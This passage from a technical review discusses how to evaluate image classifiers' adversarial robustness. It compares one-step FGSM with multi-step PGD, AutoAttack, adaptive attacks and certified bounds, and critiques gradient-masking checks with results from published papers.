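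Both measures take less computation than AutoAttack, but neither can distinguish a masked model from an undefended one. The cosine was 0.07 for the collapsed network and 0.06 for the undefended ResNet-18. The values also vary with architecture, so a tester needs a robust model of the same architecture for comparison.

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, used a measure of whether PGD had finished climbing. If xₖ is the point where PGD stops and gₖ is the gradient there, the first-order stationary condition (FOSC) for the max-norm box is

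FOSC = ε‖gₖ‖₁ − gₖ·(xₖ − x).

This is the largest further increase in the loss within the box, according to the linear approximation at xₖ. A high value means that PGD stopped while the gradient still pointed toward a higher loss. A low value is less informative because FOSC is also zero when the gradient has vanished.

Li and colleagues applied it to TRADES, which trains a model to give similar outputs on clean and attacked images. They trained networks on CIFAR-100 with identical settings but different random seeds. One network had 24.41% accuracy under ten-step PGD and 20.27% under AutoAttack. Another had 28.72% under PGD but only 10.42% under AutoAttack, so a developer who relied on PGD would have chosen the less robust network.

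The second network showed the second warning sign when Square Attack, the black-box attack in AutoAttack, lowered its accuracy to 12.15%, far below the PGD result. At the default settings, accuracy under PGD was at least eight percentage points higher than under Square Attack in seven of ten training runs. FOSC changed sharply in the epoch when the problem began, while accuracy under PGD barely changed.

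### Defences that pass all five checks

In *Imbalanced Gradients*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) ran the five checks on four defences for CIFAR-10 and found no clear sign of obfuscated gradients. The table shows error rates at 8/255, except in the column for PGD with no effective limit. The last column shows margin decomposition, the attack they designed.

| Defence | FGSM | PGD | SPSA | PGD, no limit | Margin decomposition |
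|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Adversarial interpolation | 23.06% | 27.52% | 24.80% | 100% | 54.93% |
| Feature scattering | 22.60% | 31.36% | 28.20% | 100% | 57.84% |
| Bilateral training | 28.90% | 39.05% | 36.00% | 100% | 60.61% |
| Sensible training | 27.29% | 40.14% | 37.90% | 100% | 60.09% |

PGD beat FGSM and the black-box attacks on all four defences, and its success rate reached 100% when the perturbation size was unlimited. For each defence, Ma and colleagues also took 1,000 images that had survived PGD, tried 100,000 random points around each one, and found no errors. Yet the new margin decomposition attack found many errors that PGD had missed. For sensible training, accuracy was about 60% under PGD and 40% under margin decomposition.

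They checked both the third and the fifth signs with the unlimited attack, so they did not test a moderate increase in the budget. Gomes's results for adversarial interpolation and feature scattering suggest that doubling the budget would have given some warning.

The cause is a conflict between the part of the gradient that lowers the true class's score and the part that raises a wrong class's score. When the two point in opposite directions, the attack follows the steeper one, even if following the other would have led to an error.

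A small example shows how this can trap an attack. Take an input with a single value, which the attacker may change by any δ between −2 and 2. The wrong class's score is −0.6δ. The true class's score is 1.1 for δ below −0.05, falls linearly to 0.9 as δ rises to 0.05, and stays at 0.9 after that.

At δ = 0, the true class's score has a slope of −2 and the wrong class's score has a slope of −0.6. The true class's score falls faster as δ increases, so FGSM moves to δ = 2, where the margin has grown from 1 to 2.1. PGD with small steps stalls near δ = 0.05 because the true class's score stops falling there. An attack designed only to raise the wrong class's score moves to δ = −2, where the margin is −0.1 and the model makes an error.

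Ma and colleagues built margin decomposition on this idea. For the first 20 of its 100 steps, the attack follows only one of the two parts, switching to the other at the next restart. It follows the full margin for the remaining 80. In each stage, the step size starts at twice the budget and shrinks towards zero.

In the small example, a random start to the left of −0.05 would also lead PGD to the error. Restarts helped much less on the real networks. With 100 restarts of 400 steps each, PGD still left sensible training with 56% accuracy on 1,000 images. AutoAttack lowered accuracy to 34.19% on the full test set, so imbalanced gradients undermine PGD and the five checks much more than they do AutoAttack.

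Label smoothing seems to be one cause of false robustness. When Ma and colleagues added it to an ordinary network, accuracy under PGD rose from 0% to 10.86%, but accuracy under margin decomposition stayed at 0%. When they added it to PGD training, accuracy under PGD rose from 45.32% to 51.15%, but accuracy under margin decomposition barely changed, from 44.70% to 44.54%.

Random defences can pass the checks for a different reason. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) examined parametric noise injection, which adds random noise inside a network. The defence had passed all five checks in its original paper. They trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes with a budget of 4/255. Adding noise to the weights raised accuracy under ten-step PGD from 50.94% to 60.60%. When the attacker averaged 25 gradients at each step,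 accuracy fell to 44.50%, below that of the noise-free network.

Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an attack with averaged gradients to the checks, but accept that even this may not catch every case. Athalye and colleagues also warned in 2018 that their five signs might not cover all forms of masking.

### How recent papers use the checks

Papers from 2025 and 2026 still treat passing these checks as evidence of robustness. *MPD-SGR* (2025) proposes a defence for spiking neural networks, whose units either fire or stay silent. It reports that FGSM is weaker than PGD and black-box attacks are weaker than white-box attacks, and concludes that the defence does not obfuscate gradients. All four defences in the imbalanced-gradients study also met both conditions.

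The same objection applies to *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025), which takes the consistency of its attack results as a sign of genuine robustness. Its gradient-free and black-box attacks succeeded 18.7% to 31.5% of the time, compared with 31.2% to 37.2% for gradient-based attacks. SPSA, another black-box attack, was also slightly weaker than PGD on the four defences that Ma and colleagues broke.

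*MemLoss* (2025) increases the number of PGD steps and restarts, finds only a small drop in accuracy, and interprets this as a sign that gradients are not obfuscated. But extra restarts also made little difference to the results for sensible training, even though PGD was missing many errors there. The AutoAttack results in *MemLoss* are better evidence.

*DRIFT* (2025) checks gradients by comparing the slope that backpropagation gives in a random direction with the slope measured from two nearby points, and finds close agreement. This check can expose broken gradient code or shattered gradients, but it cannot show that the gradients lead to errors elsewhere in the box. A network that has collapsed during FGSM training could pass, because its gradients are correct close to the image.

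Two papers from 2026 make similar comparisons but differ in how much they test. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) checks that PGD grows stronger between 1 and 200 steps, and uses AutoAttack to compare white-box and black-box attacks. *Fluently Lying* (2026) studies an object detector and argues that masking is not occurring, because white-box attacks had a strong effect and transfer attacks had almost none. It leaves the full AutoAttack suite and other adaptive tests to future work.

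Some researchers have instead improved the gradients that the attack uses. A spiking unit's output jumps when it fires, so training and attacks both need a smooth substitute for its derivative. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that attacking with the same substitute used in training can give a false sense of security. It tries several substitutes and counts the attack as successful if it works with any of them.

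Purification defences, which use a generative model to clean an image before classifying it, have a similar problem because the gradient must pass through many random steps. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) computes the full gradient without using more memory as the number of steps grows, and reports substantial vulnerabilities in two families of these defences. In a 2026 literature review, Talluri found no single procedure for detecting masking across deterministic, random, multimodal and agentic systems.

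## What should be run besides a one-step attack, and when is one step enough?

A tester who needs a reliable robustness figure should run at least one carefully configured multi-step attack, and preferably several that tend to miss different model errors. The tester can still run FGSM first, so that the slower attacks can skip the images on which it fools the model.

### Setting up a multi-step attack

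PGD needs enough steps to move an input value across the whole box, a distance of 2ε. With ε = 8/255, this takes at least eight steps of 2/255 or 32 steps of 0.5/255. The attack usually needs more, because the gradient can change sign on the way. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) reports that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at this ε generally level off within 100 or 1,000 steps of 1/255.

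One recommended check is to double the number of steps and see whether the attack breaks more images. If it does, the first run was too short. If it doesn't, the attack has levelled off, but it may still be far from the worst case. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, Croce and Hein found that PGD's loss tended to stop rising early at every fixed step size they chose, and that a better step-size rule reached higher values.

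Random restarts help when only some starting points lead to an error. If the share of such points is p, R independent restarts find an error with probability 1 − (1 − p)^R. Ten restarts, the minimum that Carlini and colleagues suggest, succeed 89% of the time when p is 20% but only 10% of the time when p is 1%. With p at 1%, the tester would need 230 restarts for a 90% chance of finding an error.

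A second loss function protects against failures of cross-entropy, such as vanishing gradients. Croce and Hein designed one called the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − z_other) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎).

Here z_y is the score for the true class, z_other is the highest score for any other class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. The numerator is the margin. If the scores are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, the margin is 2 and the DLR is −2/4, or −0.5. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves the DLR at −0.5, so very large scores, like those of a distilled network, don't make its gradient vanish.

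The choice of loss can matter more than the step size. Across 43 models, the best fixed-step version of PGD with cross-entropy left an average accuracy of 54.84%. Croce and Hein's automatic step-size rule lowered this to 54.00%, and also replacing cross-entropy with the DLR loss lowered it to 48.53%.

Aiming at particular wrong classes can also make an attack stronger. Feature scattering, one of the defences that passed the checks for gradient masking, kept 64.42% accuracy under the automatic attack with cross-entropy loss, 48.96% with DLR loss and five restarts, and 37.29% when the attack aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.

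Adding attacks is useful only if they differ from the ones already run. Carlini and colleagues point out that PGD and the basic iterative method are nearly identical apart from the random start, so running both adds little. They suggest including an attack that uses no gradients, though such attacks may need over 100,000 queries (runs of the model) per image.

### Combining attacks input by input

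A tester who runs several attacks should count an input as broken if any of them succeeds. In the invented example below, the model classifies all ten inputs correctly without an attack.

| Input | FGSM | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, DLR | Gradient-free | Combined |
|---:|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | broken | broken | broken | broken | broken |
| 2 | broken | broken | broken | correct | broken |
| 3 | correct | broken | broken | correct | broken |
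| 4 | correct | broken | correct | correct | broken |
| 5 | correct | correct | broken | correct | broken |
| 6 | correct | correct | broken | correct | broken |
| 7 | correct | correct | correct | broken | broken |
| 8 | correct | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| 9 | correct | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| 10 | correct | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| **Accuracy** | **80%** | **60%** | **50%** | **80%** | **30%** |

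The best single attack gives an upper bound of 50% on robust accuracy, and combining the attacks lowers that bound to 30%. Only the gradient-free attack breaks input 7, although it looks weak on its own.

If c(x, a) is 1 when the model classifies input x correctly under attack a and 0 otherwise, the general rule is

average over x of [min over a of c(x, a)] ≤ min over a of [average over x of c(x, a)].

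A combination of attacks leaves the same accuracy as the best single attack when that attack breaks every input that any of the others breaks. On real models the difference is often small. One of the larger differences in Croce and Hein's results is between 29.10% accuracy under the best single attack and 26.93% under the combination.

### What the 2017 restart experiment supports

In the experiment described earlier, Mądry and colleagues attacked ordinary and PGD-trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 from 100,000 random starts per image. They ran each attack until the loss levelled off. The final losses for each image and network clustered closely, with no extreme outliers.

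The runs ended at different peaks, which were about as far apart as random points in the box and lay in almost perpendicular directions from the clean image. Along a straight line between two peaks, the loss dipped but stayed well above its value at a random point.

Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no first-order attack, meaning one that uses gradients of the loss but no higher derivatives, would find a much higher loss than PGD does. They called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary.

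The experiment is strong evidence about PGD on these images. If more than about 3 in 100,000 starting points had led to a much higher peak, there is a 95% chance that at least one run would have found one. But every run used the same method and loss function, so the experiment can't show what a different attack would find. It also covered only two kinds of training.

Later results support the conjecture fairly well for PGD-trained networks. On a version of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, AutoAttack left 44.04% accuracy, compared with the 45.8% they measured with 20-step PGD. On their MNIST network, the most effective part of AutoAttack used no gradients and left 88.56% accuracy, compared with 90.57% for the gradient-based parts that work like PGD. The conjecture covers only gradient-based attacks, so this result doesn't contradict it, but robust accuracy depends on every point in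 the box, however an attacker finds it.

The conjecture is a poor guide to other defences. One network that Croce and Hein tested had 89.48% accuracy when the attack used the cross-entropy loss and 0.00% when it used the targeted DLR loss.

### AutoAttack

AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings, so the tester has nothing to tune:

1. APGD-CE is PGD with an automatic step size and the cross-entropy loss. It makes one run of 100 steps.
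2. APGD-T uses the same rule with a targeted version of DLR. It makes 100 steps towards each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the clean image.
3. FAB-T looks for the smallest change that causes an error, by repeatedly treating the boundary between two classes as flat. It also tries nine classes, and an error counts if it lies within the budget.
4. Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that bring the model closer to an error. It uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

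APGD starts with a step size of 2ε, which is wide enough to cross the box. At set points (after steps 22, 41, 57 and so on), it checks whether to halve the step size. It does so if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the highest loss found has not improved since. After halving, it returns to the best point so far, so the attack searches widely at first and then more closely around that point. Each step also keeps part of the previous move.

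Targeted DLR replaces z₍₃₎ in the ordinary DLR denominator with the average of the third- and fourth-highest scores. Otherwise, if the attacker targeted the class with the third-highest score, the denominator would equal the difference the attack is meant to reduce, so the loss would be −1 for every input and its gradient would be zero.

Croce and Hein retested 49 published deterministic models with AutoAttack. It gave a lower accuracy than the original paper for all but one. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The exception was a model from Qin and colleagues, for which AutoAttack gave an accuracy 0.03 points higher. The original test of that model used 180 restarts of 200 steps, or up to 36,000 gradients per image, while AutoAttack takes about 1,900 gradient steps plus its queries.

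These are some of the results. The MNIST budget is 0.3, and the CIFAR-10 budgets are 8/255 or 0.031, which is almost the same.

| Defence | Originally reported | APGD-CE | APGD-T | FAB-T | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PGD training, MNIST | 89.62% | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |
| PGD training, CIFAR-10 | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
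| Random-start FGSM training, CIFAR-10 | 46.06% | 45.90% | 43.22% | 43.74% | 53.32% | 43.21% |
| Feature scattering, CIFAR-10 | 60.6% | 64.42% | 37.29% | 38.48% | 59.12% | 36.64% |
| k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10 | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

No single attack was reliable on every model. FAB-T did not lower the 79.28% clean accuracy of k-winners-take-all, while Square Attack broke most of the images. APGD-T was the most dependable, always less than 12 points behind the best attack.

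For randomised defences, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each APGD step. They left out FAB because its adversarial examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness can make the model classify them correctly again. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported in all nine cases, and by more than 10 points in seven of them.

AutoAttack is still widely used. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and varied attacks.

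AutoAttack's ranking of models may not hold for other kinds of attacker. In *RobustBlack*, the model that best resisted AutoAttack did worse than other leading models against black-box attacks. That model combines a robust network with an ordinary one, and black-box attackers often compute their adversarial examples on ordinary networks.

### Attacks designed for one defence

Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack as a minimal test, since a new defence can fail in ways that a fixed set of attacks doesn't cover. A tester designs an adaptive attack for a particular defence after studying how the defence works.

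Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got around all thirteen of the defences they studied from leading machine-learning conferences (*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, 2020). Nearly all the original papers had included adaptive attacks, but often ones that other researchers had built for an earlier defence. The successful attacks were usually simpler than those in the original papers.

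One of the thirteen was k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which outputs are largest, so the loss jumps between many small plateaus. The gradient describes only the current plateau, which makes it almost useless for finding errors further away.

The original k-winners-take-all paper reported 50.0% accuracy for a version that also used adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the defence by estimating the average slope over a wider area, using 20,000 random perturbations at each step. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0.16%, far below what adversarial training achieves without the defence. AutoAttack had left accuracy at 18.50%. The two studies may have tested different networks, since the originally reported accuracies differ slightly, but the gap suggests that AutoAttack's fixed attacks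 missed many errors.

A defence may also include a detector that rejects suspicious images. One detector in the study added noise to an image and checked how much the class scores shifted. Its developers claimed it caught 71.4% of adversarial examples at 8/255. PGD examples are easy to catch this way because PGD keeps raising the loss, which produces unusually confident wrong answers. Tramèr and colleagues instead made the attacked image's scores match those of an ordinary image from another class. The detector then caught at most 17% of the examples, and none once the attack also accounted for the noise. AutoAttack is designed to cause wrong answers, not to evade detectors.

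Tramèr and colleagues concluded that testers cannot automate adaptive attacks. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could write attacks when given a defence's description and code. The best agent succeeded on 21% of 51 implementations of published defences. Another agent succeeded on 75% of 24 simplified exercises but only 13% of the published defences. These results are for language models available in early 2025, and later models may do much better.

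Adaptive attacks keep breaking new defences, a cycle that *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes as persistent. The problem extends beyond images. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports fully or substantially breaking 12 well-known defences for language models.

### Certified bounds

A certified bound limits robust accuracy from below, by counting the inputs for which a proof rules out any error in the box:

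certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

If a proof covered inputs 8 and 9 in the table of ten, robust accuracy on those inputs would be between 20% and 30%.

One way to prove robustness is to calculate the range each value in the network can take. Suppose an input value is 1 and the budget is 0.2, so the value can be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2. Two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, each copy it, and the margin is 0.3 + h₁ − h₂. The units are always equal, so the true margin is always 0.3. But a method that treats their ranges separately gets a lowest possible margin of 0.3 + 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.1, so it cannot certify the input. In a deep network, the gap between the calculated and true margins can grow with each layer.

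Developers can train a network so that the proof works better. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST network of this kind whose certified accuracy was 93.32% at a budget of 0.3. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so a stronger attack could break at most 64 more of the 10,000 test images.

Another method, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share p of all possible noisy copies gets that answer, where p is above one half, no change shorter than

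R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and R is a straight-line distance. With σ = 0.25 and p = 99%, R is about 0.58. A corner of the 8/255 box around a CIFAR-10 image is 1.74 away, so this guarantee covers only a box of about 2.7/255.

The method also takes a lot of computation. Showing with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 99% takes 688 noisy copies of one image, even if all get the same answer. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* notes that the guaranteed distances are typically smaller than changes people cannot see. A certificate also covers only the images the tester checked, as Carlini and colleagues pointed out in 2019.

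### When one step is enough

A one-step test is enough when a stronger attack could not change the decision based on its result. For example, showing that an undefended model is vulnerable only requires finding errors, and errors found with FGSM are as real as those found with any other attack. For the same reason, a developer can use FGSM to reject weak models, but a model that passes still needs a stronger test.

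To use FGSM to track changes to a model, the developer first has to measure the gap between the model's accuracy under FGSM and its accuracy under a strong attack. As long as the gap stays about the same, a fall in FGSM accuracy probably means a similar fall in robust accuracy. The developer should measure the gap again regularly and after any change to the training method, architecture or budget. A change in FGSM accuracy that is smaller than the uncertainty in the gap doesn't show whether robust accuracy has changed.

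One-step tracking is unsuitable for a model trained on one-step attacks unless a multi-step attack is also run throughout training, because FGSM can miss catastrophic overfitting. One-step tracking is also unsuitable for comparing defences that affect gradients differently.

### Cheap tests for large models

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* accepts FGSM as one part of an evaluation but says that testers should never use it alone. It also says that few realistic attackers could compute 100 steps but not 1,000. The main argument for tests that need less computation is that they save time. If a large model needs a tenth of a second per gradient, FGSM takes about 83 minutes on 50,000 images, while AutoAttack's gradient steps could take up to 110 days.

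The tester can often save more time by using fewer images than by using a weaker attack. In the same 83 minutes, the tester could run 100-step PGD five times on each of 100 images. The standard error of the accuracy estimate would be about five points when accuracy is near 50%. Running FGSM on all 50,000 images would reduce the standard error to 0.2 points, but it could overstate robust accuracy by 30 points or more, and the tester would not know by how much.

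A tester can also combine the two tests. Suppose 60% of the 50,000 images survive FGSM, and the tester then runs a strong attack on 200 randomly chosen survivors. If the strong attack breaks 40 of them, the estimated accuracy under both attacks is 60% × 80% = 48%, with a standard error of about 1.7 points. Running the strong attack on 200 images drawn at random from the whole set would give a standard error of about 3.5 points.

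In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) compared 326 ImageNet models using a test that needs less compute than AutoAttack. They combined accuracy under FGSM and PGD, relative to clean accuracy, into one score. They considered AutoAttack unsuitable because it reduced almost every model without adversarial training to below 10% accuracy, leaving little difference to compare. A smaller perturbation budget could also have restored those differences without switching to a weaker attack.

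The low-compute score and AutoAttack had a rank correlation of 0.64, and most of Hesse and colleagues' conclusions about training methods were the same under both. One exception would matter a great deal to someone choosing a robust model. Models trained with a recipe called A1, which does not use adversarial training, looked similar to adversarially trained models on the low-compute score (averages of 0.47 and 0.52) but did far worse under AutoAttack (0.05 and 0.68). The adversarially trained models scored higher under AutoAttack than on the low-compute score, which suggests that the tests used different perturbation budgets, so the attacks' strength may not explain the whole disagreement.

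Even 50-step PGD can be a poor substitute for AutoAttack, as the results for SSAT showed. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), another network trained on one-step attacks had 51.31% accuracy under PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack at 8/255.

Talluri compared the Robustness Diagnostic Index, the attack-free screening method described earlier, with AutoAttack on only ten CIFAR-10 models from the RobustBench leaderboard. The 95% interval for the rank correlation runs from 0.71 to 0.93, so the index may put about two to seven of the 45 pairs of models in the wrong order. The error could be larger for very large models, where a fast test would save the most computation.
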